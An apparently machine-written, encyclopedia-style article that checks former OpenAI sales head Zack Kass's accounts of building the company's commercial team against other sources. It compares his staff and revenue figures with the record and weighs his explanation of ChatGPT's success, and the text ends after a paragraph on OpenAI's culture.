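# Zack Kass on building OpenAI's commercial team

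## Who Zack Kass is and where he has described his time at OpenAI

Zack Kass is an American business adviser, speaker and author who was Head of Go-to-Market at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He joined in 2021, when OpenAI sold its language models mostly to software developers, and had left by September 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old. He has since described those years in an op-ed, a book and many interviews, which give a salesman's view of a company that outsiders know mainly through its researchers and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

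Zack Kass is executive-in-residence at the University of Virginia's McIntire School of Commerce. According to the school's biography, *Zack Kass*, he built OpenAI's teams for sales, partnerships and customer success. (Other biographies list "solutions" instead of customer success.) These teams belong to go-to-market, the business term for the part of a company that brings a product to paying customers. Sales staff find buyers and agree terms with them. Customer success staff help buyers get the product working after they sign. The partnerships team makes deals with companies that resell the product or build on it.

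None of these people train models. When Kass says "we" about what OpenAI built, he generally means the whole company and not his own teams. In the post that introduced ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) thanked more than eighty people by name, but not Kass. His absence shows that he saw the work from the commercial side of the company. It is weak evidence about his part in the launch, since those named appear to be researchers and engineers, and a head of sales would hardly expect to be listed with them.

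### What OpenAI sold between 2020 and 2023

OpenAI started as a research laboratory and had no commercial product until 11 June 2020, when it opened a private beta of its API (application programming interface), a service that lets developers use OpenAI's models in their own software and pay by use. OpenAI (2020) described it as a "text in, text out" interface. A developer's program sends a prompt to OpenAI's servers, and a model from the GPT-3 family returns text that continues it. Developers can steer the result by putting a few examples of the output they want in the prompt, or by training the model further on a larger set of examples.

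The first testers included Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) that the beta was free for two months.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to its models instead of publishing them. The income would help pay for its research, safety and policy work; few companies could afford to run such large models themselves; and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the service. It also reviewed every application before it went live, asking how risky it was and who would use it, so a customer who agreed to buy access to the API still needed OpenAI's approval to launch.

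OpenAI's business was under way before Kass had much to do with it. In September 2020 the company announced that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. Around March 2021, nine months after the API's launch, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications running on GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers, and 4.5 billion words generated a day.

Those developers bought a model with no finished product around it. Kass calls the missing part the application layer, meaning the product a person uses, such as a chat window. API customers had to build that layer themselves, whereas OpenAI built it for ChatGPT.

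The main releases of the period, with the 2023 dates largely from Datanami's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023), were these:

- 11 June 2020: the GPT-3 API, in private beta.
- April 2022: DALL-E 2, a model that makes images from written descriptions.
- During 2022: GPT-3.5, a series of language models that succeeded GPT-3.
- 30 November 2022: ChatGPT, as a free "research preview" running on a GPT-3.5 model.
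- February 2023: ChatGPT Plus, the paid subscription.
- March 2023: ChatGPT through the API early in the month, then GPT-4 in the middle of it.
- 28 August 2023: ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) promised buyers stronger security and privacy and unlimited faster access to GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 is the only entry without a clear release date. OpenAI says the model behind ChatGPT finished training in early 2022, but AIwire (2022) reported in December 2022 that the company had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared. Kass dates its release to June 2022. Kass and AIwire can both be right if OpenAI was already offering a model from the series by June without using the name.

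### From CrowdFlower to Lilt

Kass grew up in Santa Barbara, California, where his father is an oncologist. He went to Berkeley in 2005 to study history and also took a few computer science courses. He gives his fullest account of what followed in the introduction to *The Next Renaissance* (2026), his book about the future of AI.

Kass got his first job through a poker game. Lukas Biewald, one of the players and chief executive of a start-up called CrowdFlower (later Figure Eight), told Kass he would hire him if he won. Kass does not say outright whether he did, but a month later he had an offer of $28 an hour. He was to help CrowdFlower move from a studio apartment to a proper office in San Francisco's Mission District. He spent his first night there assembling IKEA desks while his new colleagues argued about how smart machines could eventually get.

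CrowdFlower sold data labelling, in which large numbers of people mark up examples for software to learn from. Kass explained where the idea came from in an October 2025 podcast interview, Modern CTO's *Launching ChatGPT with Zack Kass, Former Head GTM at OpenAI*. Biewald and his co-founder had worked on search at Yahoo, which was changing how it judged its results. The older measure, precision, is the share of results that are relevant. The newer one, discounted cumulative gain, adds up how relevant each result is, giving less weight to those further down the page, so somebody has to grade every result. Yahoo needed a huge number of human graders, and Biewald built a front end to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to get them. CrowdFlower turned this way of recruiting graders into a business.

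Kass writes that he went from furniture to building "one of the first go-to-market organizations in applied AI". He highlights two projects from those years. In Project 4636, CrowdFlower's platform helped turn more than 100,000 text messages from survivors of the 2010 Haiti earthquake into maps for relief workers. The other was early work with Facebook and Instagram on detecting hate speech and harmful images.

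Champions Speakers, an agency that books him for events, lists him as senior account executive at the company from 2009, director of sales from 2012 and vice president of sales and customer success from 2013. It then lists him in 2015 as director of enterprise sales at Mixpanel, which sells software for analysing how people use websites and apps. Kass leaves Mixpanel out when he tells his own story, presumably because it does not fit a story about AI. The omission matters a little, because podcast biographies credit him with sixteen years at the forefront of AI, a figure that counts every year from 2009 to 2025.

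In 2017 he joined Lilt, a translation company with roots at Stanford. The agency lists him as an adviser that year and as vice president of revenue from 2018. Lilt had language models that could translate, but few companies wanted to buy a language model, so it sold translation to large companies as a service and used machine translation to provide it more cheaply. On Modern CTO, Kass called this a "workaround" and described himself as one of the first people to sell large language models. He seems to be applying that label in hindsight, since few buyers in 2017 would have recognised the term. Still, he did have unusual experience, having spent several years getting companies to pay for what a language model could do.

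### How he got the job, and when

Kass says OpenAI hired him after its head of applied, the executive in charge of turning research into products, called Biewald and asked, "Do you know anyone who can sell AI?" Biewald replied that not many people had done it and suggested Kass. On Modern CTO, Kass said this happened "just before OpenAI launched GPT-3".

The date is a problem because the GPT-3 API opened in June 2020, but Kass writes in his book that he joined OpenAI in 2021, as one of its first hundred employees. Champions Speakers also gives 2021. The call may have come in 2020 and the job the following year. Kass may also have meant a later, wider opening of the API, which began as a closed test. Or, after telling the story many times, he may remember the call as closer to the API's opening than it was. Neither Biewald nor the caller, whom Kass does not name, is on record about it, so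 the anecdote rests on Kass's word. It is still plausible, because Biewald knew him well and few people had a record of selling this kind of software.

In the same passage, Kass says he launched "3, 3.5, 4, ChatGPT, 4o" at OpenAI, which cannot all be right. If he joined in 2021, he missed the first launch of GPT-3, though he would have sold it afterwards. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, long after he left. He may have misspoken, or the transcript, which spells his surname "Cass", may be wrong. The book is the more reliable source for dates.

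The months in which he joined and left OpenAI are not public. The best evidence for his departure is the op-ed by Kass (2023), *I left OpenAI to support the AI revolution*, which Fortune published on 22 September 2023. He writes about his work at OpenAI in the past tense but does not say when he left. ChatGPT Enterprise, the product that would have concerned his teams most, had gone on sale only twenty-five days earlier, so it is unclear whether he was still there for its launch. The biography in International Bar Association's *Paris 2023 Keynote Speaker* (2023), for a speech on 31 October, describes him as "most recently serving" at OpenAI but, in the next sentence, as still responsible for its sales.

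### Where he has told the story

The Fortune op-ed is the earliest of his accounts and among the least detailed. Kass writes that he was "at the nexus of formulating strategies" at OpenAI, then makes his main argument, that businesses should adopt AI quickly. The piece includes no figures about the company or scenes from inside it.

Kass gives more detail in later interviews. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Former OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*, a long podcast interview, he gives staff numbers for several launches and talks about the company's culture. Info-Tech, a research and advisory firm, announced the episode in *Former OpenAI Leader Zack Kass Joins Info-Tech's "Digital Disruption" Podcast* on 3 March 2025, about a year and a half after he left OpenAI. He returned to the podcast that August for a more philosophical conversation about war, psychopaths and the meaning of life. The Modern CTO interview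 of October 2025 is the most useful single source on OpenAI, because the host asked him directly what selling there had been like. It includes the hiring story, revenue figures and his explanation of why ChatGPT took off.

Kass's book *The Next Renaissance* came out on 13 January 2026, according to Kirkus Reviews' favorable review, also titled *The Next Renaissance*. Its chapters cover the future of education, finance, healthcare and work, and his time at OpenAI takes up about two paragraphs of the introduction. He seems to have kept that part short on purpose. "I didn't write this book for any of my former OpenAI colleagues," he says in Jorgenson's podcast *The Next Renaissance, AI Reality vs Hype, and a Movement of Hope*, adding that he wrote it for his mother. In Modern CTO's *What Will Usher in the Next Renaissance with Zack Kass*, also from 2026, the intended readers are instead parents;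 his daughter was born three months before publication. Other interviews about the book, such as McKinsey's *Author Talks* and GRIP's *Zack Kass on today's AI-driven renaissance*, also concentrate on what AI will do to society.

All of these accounts date from after he left OpenAI, when he was working as an adviser and speaker. He was not writing about his work for the public while he was there. He writes that he has worked with the leadership teams of more than 350 of the Fortune 1,000, the largest American companies by revenue, and that he has spoken to hundreds of thousands of people. Those clients hire him in large part because of his old job title. This gives him a commercial reason to present his years at OpenAI as important and his own part as central, though it does not make him unreliable.

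The many short biographies of Kass don't add much support either. The McIntire School, Champions Speakers, Info-Tech and Modern CTO all credit him, word for word, with "channeling OpenAI's innovative research into tangible business solutions", so the text almost certainly has a single origin, most likely Kass or his office. GRIP introduces him as one of OpenAI's first 100 employees, which matches the claim in his book and is probably not a separate finding.

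When Jorgenson asked why business audiences give him standing ovations, Kass said, "I'm a good storyteller and I worked on this a lot." On Modern CTO, he said he tells his ChatGPT story "over and over". Stories practiced this way keep their point, but the details can change. Kass puts OpenAI's annual revenue when he arrived at $2 million on the podcast and $1 million in the book three months later.

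## What Kass says he built, and how his figures compare with the record

According to his biography on Modern CTO, Kass built OpenAI's sales, solutions and partnerships teams and was also "a personal adviser to many executives" who were introducing the technology at their companies. Advising buyers would have been part of the work, because a company that bought access to the API still had to decide what to build with it.

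He names none of those buyers when he talks about selling for OpenAI. The International Bar Association biography credits him with AI strategies at some of the world's largest organizations and governments, without naming any. The companies named in his biographies come from his later advisory business. According to Modern CTO's biography, he continues to advise boards "including Coca-Cola, Morgan Stanley, and Samsung".

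That list is easy to misread because Coca-Cola and Morgan Stanley were also OpenAI customers. Morgan Stanley was using an OpenAI model to search financial documents by 2023, according to *OpenAI Gears Up for Business*, a DeepLearning.AI summary of reporting by The Information. Kass may have worked on that account, but he doesn't claim that he did.

The same summary describes what OpenAI was selling to businesses in his last year there. Khan Academy used OpenAI's technology for a teaching chatbot, and Salesforce used it to write emails and summarize customer feedback. Salesforce and a start-up called Kraftful also bought dedicated server capacity, for which OpenAI quoted prices from $264,000 a year for GPT-3.5 to $1.584 million for the most powerful version of GPT-4. The summary attributes the sales effort to a head of sales who joined in June 2022 and to her team, without mentioning Kass.

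### Kass and Aliisa Rosenthal

The head of sales was Aliisa Rosenthal, previously a vice president of sales at the software company WalkMe and now an investor at Acrew Capital. *OpenAI's former head of sales is entering VC* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, calls her OpenAI's "first commercial hire", which can't be literally true because the same sentence mentions a couple of sales reps who were there before her. Rosenthal told Goldman in an early 2024 interview for VentureBeat that the whole go-to-market team had about 15 people when she joined.

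If Kass arrived in 2021 and built the teams, as he says, that would explain who recruited those 15 people, but Rosenthal doesn't mention him in either article. Fortune may have meant that she was the first senior commercial hire. That would still conflict with Kass's account, unless he joined in a more junior job and became Head of Go-to-Market later. He says what year he joined the company but not when he got the title.

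It is also unclear whether Rosenthal ever reported to Kass. By early 2024 her boss was Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, but Kass had left by then. She remembers talking to Lightcap in her second week, but she could have done so without working for him. Goldman doesn't say who her boss was while Kass was there, and the two job titles don't make it clear.

Rosenthal's numbers vary between accounts, as Kass's do. In Genesis Accelerator's *The Launch OpenAI Never Planned*, an account of a session with start-up founders, she starts with two sales reps and has five people, one of them on paternity leave, when demand for ChatGPT arrives. In a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Reverse-Engineering the AI Buyer* (2026), she and four reps face about 10,000 inquiries a day. According to the blurb for another interview, Peak XV's *How OpenAI went from $10M to $10B ARR*, the team grew from four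 reps to more than 300 people.

These figures are mostly consistent if the small ones count salespeople and the large ones count everyone in go-to-market. In June 2022, the team of 15 would have included two reps. At ChatGPT's launch, Rosenthal and her four reps would have belonged to a team that she told VentureBeat had about 30 people. Peak XV compares the number of reps at the beginning with the size of the whole organization at the end, which makes the growth look steeper than it was.

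The go-to-market team had grown to almost 150 people by early 2024. It therefore had between 30 and 150 people when Kass left, most of whom had probably been there less than a year.

### Whether OpenAI's products sold themselves

Joel Beasley, the host of Modern CTO, asked Kass whether selling for OpenAI had been hard or easy, suggesting that a company with a teleportation machine would have plenty of customers. Kass answered "both". He compared OpenAI's staff to the children of very successful parents, who have every advantage and are expected to do even better. He said growth at OpenAI "was 20 million to a billion", rather than $5 million to $10 million.

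That is close to the company's own plan. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported from internal documents that OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, $200 million for 2023 and more than $1 billion for 2024, a more than thirtyfold increase in two years.

Kass says one of the hardest parts was protecting talent density, the share of exceptional people in a team. "You need to hire an exceptional team and not compromise," he told Beasley. A team that has to grow quickly is under pressure to compromise. In the VentureBeat interview, Rosenthal describes the same problem of hiring "like crazy" while keeping the bar high, and she is more specific about the bar. OpenAI had her build a Python app as part of her own interviews, and she made a small translation bot. She looked for salespeople who were not "coin-operated", and her team worked without quotas or commission.

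Kass also says that ChatGPT attracted a great deal of interest but "still didn't sell itself", and that OpenAI needed people to sell and support it. Rosenthal's account supports this, although much of the work she describes was handling existing demand rather than creating it. Companies asked her for single sign-on (which lets employees log in with their work account), a non-disclosure agreement and an invoice, and she had none of them. She spent nine months asking for a business version of ChatGPT before OpenAI approved one.

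She also had to turn business away. One large company wanted to sign a $20 million deal on the spot, with no use in mind, so that it could put out a press release. She pushed back because OpenAI made its money from the text customers processed, and this company had no plans to process any. Her first big enterprise customer had already taken up 90% of her internal resources. After that, she ranked prospects by how much they would use the models and how difficult they were to work with. One of her first choices, in December 2022, was Fin, a customer service product from the software company Intercom.

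The best evidence against Kass's claim comes from after he left. In January 2024 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT that companies could buy online without talking to anyone. By Rosenthal's account, it grew much faster than the enterprise version and took customers away from her sales reps. "It turns out most people just didn't want to talk to a salesperson," she told the AI Engineer audience. This suggests that ChatGPT needed little selling to small and medium-sized companies. Kass's claim is stronger for large companies, where legal and security reviews can delay even a purchase that everyone wants.

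Kass doesn't recommend OpenAI as a model for other companies. When people ask him for go-to-market advice, he says he can give them plenty, "but not from OpenAI. That is an anomaly." He attributes the anomaly to the scale and surprise of what happened, not to the work being easy. Rosenthal gives a similar warning about pay. She says OpenAI could do without commission partly because its staff held shares in a company whose value kept rising, and that most companies would struggle to recruit good enterprise salespeople without it.

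### How many people worked at OpenAI

In his interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Kass says OpenAI had 90 people when it released GPT-3.5, 130 when it released ChatGPT and 200 when it released GPT-4. He gives the figures twice to show how much a small team can do, but all three look too low.

Kahn put OpenAI's staff at around 300 in January 2023. Sam Altman put it at 375 that month, according to a 2024 Observer profile of the company's leaders. Kass's figures and Altman's can both be right only if OpenAI's staff nearly tripled in the two months after ChatGPT came out and then fell by almost half before the company released GPT-4 in March.

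His earliest figure, 90 people at the time of GPT-3.5, has the same problem. Kass dates GPT-3.5 to June 2022, the month Rosenthal joined, and she remembers a company of roughly 200 people. She is working from memory too, but her number fits much better with 375 the following January. Kass's figure is also hard to reconcile with his own book, which says he joined as one of the first hundred employees in 2021. For both to be true, OpenAI would have had to hire almost nobody for a year, or lose people as fast as it hired them.

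The launch post for ChatGPT thanks eighty-odd people, and Rosenthal counts about 30 in go-to-market. If OpenAI had 130 employees at the time, only about 20 were left to cover law, finance, policy, communications and all the research unconnected with ChatGPT.

The true figures were probably about twice those Kass gives. He may be remembering numbers from a year or so earlier, or counting only part of the company. His broader point still largely holds, because 375 is a small staff for a company whose new product had attracted more than a million users in five days.

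### Revenue of $2 billion

Kass writes in his book that he helped OpenAI grow "from $1M to $2B in annual revenue". On Modern CTO, he gave the starting figure as $2 million, which would make the growth 1,000-fold rather than 2,000-fold. That $1 million discrepancy, at a company that was barely selling anything yet, is a smaller problem than the $2 billion figure.

The starting figure is hard to check because good numbers for 2021 are scarce. Sacra's *OpenAI* estimates that the company was earning at a rate of $36 million a year in 2021. That looks too high, because it would mean that sales fell in 2022. OpenAI projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 in its own documents, and SiliconANGLE (2024) gives $28 million.

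Rosenthal recalls revenue when she joined in mid-2022 as "a couple million" in her conference talk, about $5 million in the Genesis Accelerator session and about $10 million in the Peak XV blurb. She doesn't say what period these figures cover. Revenue of $28 million in 2022 averages $2.3 million a month, so her lower figures make most sense as totals for 2021. If they are, Kass's $1 million or $2 million is about right for the year he arrived.

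The $2 billion figure depends on what "annual revenue" means. Strictly, it is the money a company takes in over twelve months, whereas a run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The two are nearly equal when sales are steady, but OpenAI's sales in 2023 were far from steady.

In late August 2023, Taylor (2023) wrote that OpenAI was reportedly earning $80 million a month, a run rate of $960 million a year. Actual revenue for the year so far was much lower. Willison (2024) quotes a New York Times report that monthly revenue reached $300 million in August 2024, up 1,700% since the beginning of 2023. That is 18 times the starting figure, so OpenAI began 2023 at about $17 million a month. If revenue then rose in a straight line to $80 million in August, the first eight months brought in about $390 million.

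The run rate kept climbing that autumn. McKay, in *OpenAI's Revenue Skyrockets to $1.3 Billion Annualized Rate*, relays a report that Altman gave staff that figure in October, and The Irish Times (2024) reports that the rate reached $2 billion in December.

| Date | Revenue per month | Run rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | about $17 million | about $200 million | calculated from Willison |
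| August 2023 | about $80 million | about $960 million | Taylor |
| October 2023 | about $108 million | $1.3 billion | McKay |
| December 2023 | about $167 million | $2 billion | The Irish Times |

Kass had left OpenAI by 22 September 2023, when his op-ed appeared, so $2 billion is too high as either a run rate or annual revenue. OpenAI reached that run rate about three months later, in December. Annual revenue took longer to reach $2 billion, because OpenAI had started 2023 at a tenth of December's pace. Kass could defend a run rate of about $1 billion, which is still 500 or 1,000 times where he started. He may have picked up the larger number after newspapers published it in February 2024.

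It is unclear how much of the growth came from his teams. SiliconANGLE attributes the rapid rise in sales to ChatGPT Plus, which individuals could buy without meeting a salesperson. Kass writes only that he "helped" the company grow, which is fair.

### Enterprise sales after Kass

ChatGPT Enterprise had been on sale for less than a month when Kass's op-ed appeared, so nearly all of its growth came after he left. By early 2024 it had more than 260 corporate customers and 150,000 users. Rosenthal, whose team had spent nine months asking for the product, says it initially cost $60 per user per month. At that price, 150,000 users would bring in $9 million a month, only about a twentieth of OpenAI's revenue in December 2023. Businesses were also paying separately for the API.

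The high price also limited how widely customers used the product, because companies bought it only for some employees, such as developers. OpenAI later switched to a lower base fee plus usage charges, which Rosenthal says brought in more companies and led to wider use within them.

According to Epoch AI, a research organization, OpenAI's revenue run rate grew from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. Sacra estimates that it reached $40 billion in July 2026, with more than half of revenue coming from businesses. Two commercial leaders, Lightcap and chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, left in August 2026, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, while the company was trying to overtake Anthropic in sales to large businesses.

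## Why Kass says ChatGPT succeeded where the API had not

Kass gives the model itself little credit for ChatGPT's success. He made his case most fully on Modern CTO in October 2025, and it goes like this:

- OpenAI released GPT-3.5 to developers in June 2022, four months or a little more before ChatGPT.
- Few people used it. Kass remembers colleagues wondering, "Why aren't people flooding the API? Why is it still so niche?"
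- OpenAI meant ChatGPT to show people what the API could do, so that more of them would use the API.
- The model inside ChatGPT was nearly the same as the one developers already had. Kass calls it "slightly dialogue-aligned", meaning that OpenAI had trained it a little for conversation.
- The breakthrough was therefore the application layer, the chat window that OpenAI built around the model.

He counts this as one of three epiphanies he had at OpenAI and offers it as advice to people who don't know what to build. He says a good product is one people can use without changing their behavior much. He goes as far as saying the application layer matters "as much, if not more, than anything else".

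### When developers got GPT-3.5

Kass has the dates wrong, but the right ones help his argument. (Even by his own dates, the gap between June and 30 November is at least five months.)

OpenAI released two models, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002, in a post about editing and inserting text, dated 15 March 2022 in an archived index of its blog. OpenAI described them as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its model for writing code, and only later listed both as GPT-3.5 (the bookmarking site klotz has a copy of the list). Developers therefore had GPT-3.5 for eight and a half months before ChatGPT came out, probably without knowing it.

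Outside developers did not have ChatGPT's own model, though. The closest model on the API was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Jan Leike, the head of OpenAI's alignment team, was discussing its limitations on Twitter on 28 November, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. ChatGPT came out two days later, so developers had no time to build a rival on text-davinci-003.

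### Why the API stayed niche

"Niche" is a fair word for the API. In November 2021, OpenAI counted "tens of thousands of developers" using it, while ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Use of the API was still growing, however. OpenAI's *Outage for text-davinci-002* (2022) attributes the model's 57-minute outage on 17 November 2022 to network problems caused by an increase in connections.

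The best evidence for Kass's argument is Jasper, an OpenAI customer he doesn't mention. Jasper sold a writing tool that put templates and a friendly interface around GPT-3, and it reached a revenue run rate of $42.5 million in its first twelve months, according to Sacra's *OpenAI API Enabled Rapid AI Apps*. OpenAI's own revenue for 2022 was about $28 million, so Jasper's figure is striking even though it is a run rate rather than a full year's revenue.

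Developers also had less freedom than Kass implies, because OpenAI had to approve their applications and was especially wary of chatbots. In a thread on its developer forum, *Is it allowed if I use the API*, someone asks about building an open-ended conversational AI and is told no, because people might become attached to it, misuse it or rely on it for medical or legal advice. Another thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, lists dangers including a chatbot that encourages gambling or self-harm.

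OpenAI loosened its controls only weeks before releasing ChatGPT. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* shows that developers could launch without waiting for approval from 25 October 2022 and no longer had to register their applications from 9 November. It is unclear how strictly OpenAI was still enforcing its chatbot rules by then. If it was enforcing them, Kass's story needs correcting, because developers may have seen the value of a general chat window but OpenAI would not let them build one.

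### What the launch was for

None of the other insiders who have described the launch says that its purpose was to promote the API. OpenAI wrote at the time that it wanted to get users' feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, and Mark Chen, now chief research officer, also emphasize fast feedback. The team kept the product so small that it had no chat history, which became the first thing users asked for.

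Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gives a different reason in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. GPT-4 had finished training in about August 2022, and he wanted OpenAI to have "battle-tested" servers before releasing it. Altman traces the idea to the Playground, a web page where API customers could try the models without writing code. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’ for Your Life*, he says few people built great businesses on GPT-3 but many loved talking to it in the Playground, even though "it was terrible at chat".

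OpenAI also nearly released a different product. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on more specialized products, then returned to it in November when those failed to catch on inside the company. Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024) reports that the team also debated a narrower tool for meetings, writing or coding, but co-founder John Schulman argued for keeping it general. OpenAI seems to have been looking for a product, not just a demonstration for developers.

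Some indirect evidence supports Kass. OpenAI ran a feedback contest alongside the launch, with a prize of up to $500 in API credits. Brad Lightcap recalls that OpenAI then saw itself largely as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. The API was the main thing Kass had to sell, so he would naturally have seen a free public demonstration as advertising for it. He is probably right about how his side of the company saw ChatGPT, but advertising the API was at most one of several purposes.

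### What training for dialogue added

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. If its training stops there, it may respond to a question with more questions, since questions often come in lists. OpenAI used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback to get more useful answers. For ChatGPT, the steps were:

1. Human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. OpenAI mixed in data from InstructGPT, an earlier model that it had trained to follow instructions.
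2. Trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked some of its messages, generated alternatives and had the trainers rank them.
3. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers by how much people would like them.
4. It adjusted the chatbot to produce answers that scored higher, and went through the process several times.

When OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, it gave developers an example of what human feedback can do, which xguru (2022) reproduces. The prompt asked which backend frameworks someone could use for a web application, and for their pros and cons. The older text-davinci-002 listed Django, Ruby on Rails and Express.js with a note that each had pros and cons, but didn't give any, while the new model began a numbered list.

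Heaven (2023) interviewed four of the people who made ChatGPT for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, and they agree with Kass up to a point about how much this mattered. Leike said ChatGPT was not "a fundamentally more capable model" than earlier ones. Schulman said the models' scores on standard tests didn't differ much. Someone on the OpenAI podcast, apparently the host Andrew Mayne, also remembers the test results looking the same.

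But Schulman added that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable" and better at working out what people wanted. Liam Fedus, another of its makers, said the team had only "added some conversational data" and adjusted the training a bit, yet the data had "a big positive impact". Standard tests measure whether a model can get the right answer but not how carefully a person has to word the question, which matters a lot to someone who has never used a language model.

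Kass is right that the change to the model was small, but he is less convincing when he treats it as unimportant. Some of the ease of use that he credits to the application layer came from training the model to hold a conversation, and the chat window would have been little use without that.

### What OpenAI's staff expected

Almost nobody at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Weeks before the launch, the executive team spent an entire meeting on whether to release it. Lightcap described the meeting to CNBC in December 2023, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. He said that people weren't sure it was worth their time and that OpenAI was short of computing capacity. Altman favored "just trying it".

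The doubts lasted until the night before launch, when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions. As one guest on the OpenAI podcast remembers it, Sutskever found only about five of the answers acceptable. The product was still called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until roughly that night.

Brockman told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". He expected no more than a single Twitter thread with 5,000 likes, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023). According to a passage quoted by Willison (2023), some employees started a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000, and many employees didn't notice the launch. OpenAI called ChatGPT a "low-key research preview", and staff later put the phrase on laptop stickers.

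Turley remembers thinking on the first day that the dashboard must be broken. On the second, he attributed the numbers to Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he thought the craze would pass. By the fourth day he believed ChatGPT would change the world. Chen says his parents finally stopped asking him to work for Google.

All this supports Kass's memory that the response surprised OpenAI, but it gives less support to his explanation. Brockman says staff were comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, which they already had, and could see only the older model's flaws. They may have underestimated the model as much as they underestimated the chat interface. OpenAI had also given a pre-release version of ChatGPT to about 200 testers, and had to pay them to use it. Fedus found the private beta more encouraging, and it made him think people might really enjoy the product.

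### Kass's later explanation: the price

Kass gave another reason for ChatGPT's success when he returned to Modern CTO in 2026. While arguing with the host about why most homes don't have a robot vacuum cleaner, he said that ChatGPT and Anthropic's chatbot Claude spread so quickly because "it's so cheap", not because the technology is amazing. He argued that people will try almost anything that is free, and that even a small cost can stop them from doing something that is obviously good for them.

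This contradicts what he said a few months earlier if taken literally, but he was making different comparisons. In 2025 he compared ChatGPT with the API and gave the application layer as the main reason. In 2026 he compared it with household robots that can cost thousands of dollars, and gave the price. In both interviews he plays down the technology and says people adopt what is easy to try. A free chat window is easier to try than a paid one, so the second explanation mostly adds to the first.

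ChatGPT was free at launch, which weakens Kass's lesson for other businesses. A company that follows his advice and builds a great customer experience will usually have to charge for it.

The API was not expensive either, at $0.02 for 1,000 tokens (about 750 words), so a short exchange cost around a cent. Most people probably stayed away because they had to open a developer account and, outside the Playground, write a program. Kass's point about friction applies to that effort as well as to the money.

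ChatGPT differed from the earlier products in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say how much each one mattered:

| Product | Trained for dialogue | Free | Usable without code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API before ChatGPT | No | No | No | Tens of thousands of developers |
| Playground | No | No | Yes | People enjoyed chatting, though it was bad at it |
| Jasper | No | No | Yes | $42.5 million run rate within a year |
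| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | A million users in five days |

Jasper and the Playground suggest that removing the need to code was valuable even when a product was neither trained for dialogue nor free. Neither reached nearly as many people as ChatGPT, so something else must have mattered too.

Earlier chatbots are a bigger problem for Kass's explanation, because they had an application layer and still failed. Fedus thought the odds were against ChatGPT because there had been "so many prior attempts at a general-purpose chatbot." Weeks before the launch, Meta released a bot called Galactica, then took it down after it generated false research. If a chat window and a low price were enough, one of these bots should have caught on. The quality of the model must explain part of the difference, even though OpenAI had already had a model that good for months.

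A fairer test would have given some people text-davinci-002 in a free chat window and others ChatGPT's model in the same window. A third group could have paid a small fee. If people had liked the older model just as much, Kass's original argument would look very strong. There is no sign that OpenAI tried this before the launch, and afterward it was too late for a clean comparison. When the chat model came to the API in March 2023, it cost a tenth as much as text-davinci-003, according to a Chinese copy of OpenAI's documentation on dao-ai. Developers had also heard of ChatGPT by then, so any rush to the API could have come from the better model, the lower price or the publicity.

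### Launch day and his mother's first prompt

In his book, Kass calls 30 November 2022 "a rupture in time". He says "we released ChatGPT" from OpenAI's offices, but gives no details of what he did that day. He recalls realizing that, after fifteen years of building AI systems, he was no longer needed to prove that the technology was valuable. "Now it was people who needed help," he writes, meaning leaders, workers, parents and communities who had to understand its risks and decide how to use it.

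The most telling moment for Kass was watching his mother try ChatGPT for the first time. As she typed her first prompt, he felt something he hadn't felt since the early days of the web. He saw only "possibility" in her face, not fear or reverence. He doesn't say what she typed, what ChatGPT answered or when this happened.

The scene fits his argument about the application layer, because his mother would never have written a program to use GPT-3.5 but could type into a box. It also fits his later point about price, since ChatGPT was free to try.

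The passage is less reliable as a record of what he thought at the time. Turley needed four days to believe the numbers, and Altman was still telling staff at the Christmas party that the excitement would die down. Kass may have foreseen more than they did, but he probably reached his conclusion gradually and attached it to launch day later. The mention of fifteen years also suggests this, since he had started at CrowdFlower only about thirteen years before ChatGPT came out.

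The conclusion also suits his next career as an adviser, which may be why he chose this scene from around the launch for the book.

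## OpenAI's culture, his departure and the lessons he draws

In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, Kass recalled that people at OpenAI cared much more about the technology than about getting rich from it. He said very few of the colleagues he spent time with made "any mention of the wealth that was being created". They rarely discussed liquidity events, when employees can turn their shares into cash, because they were fixated on building something that "moves the world forward".

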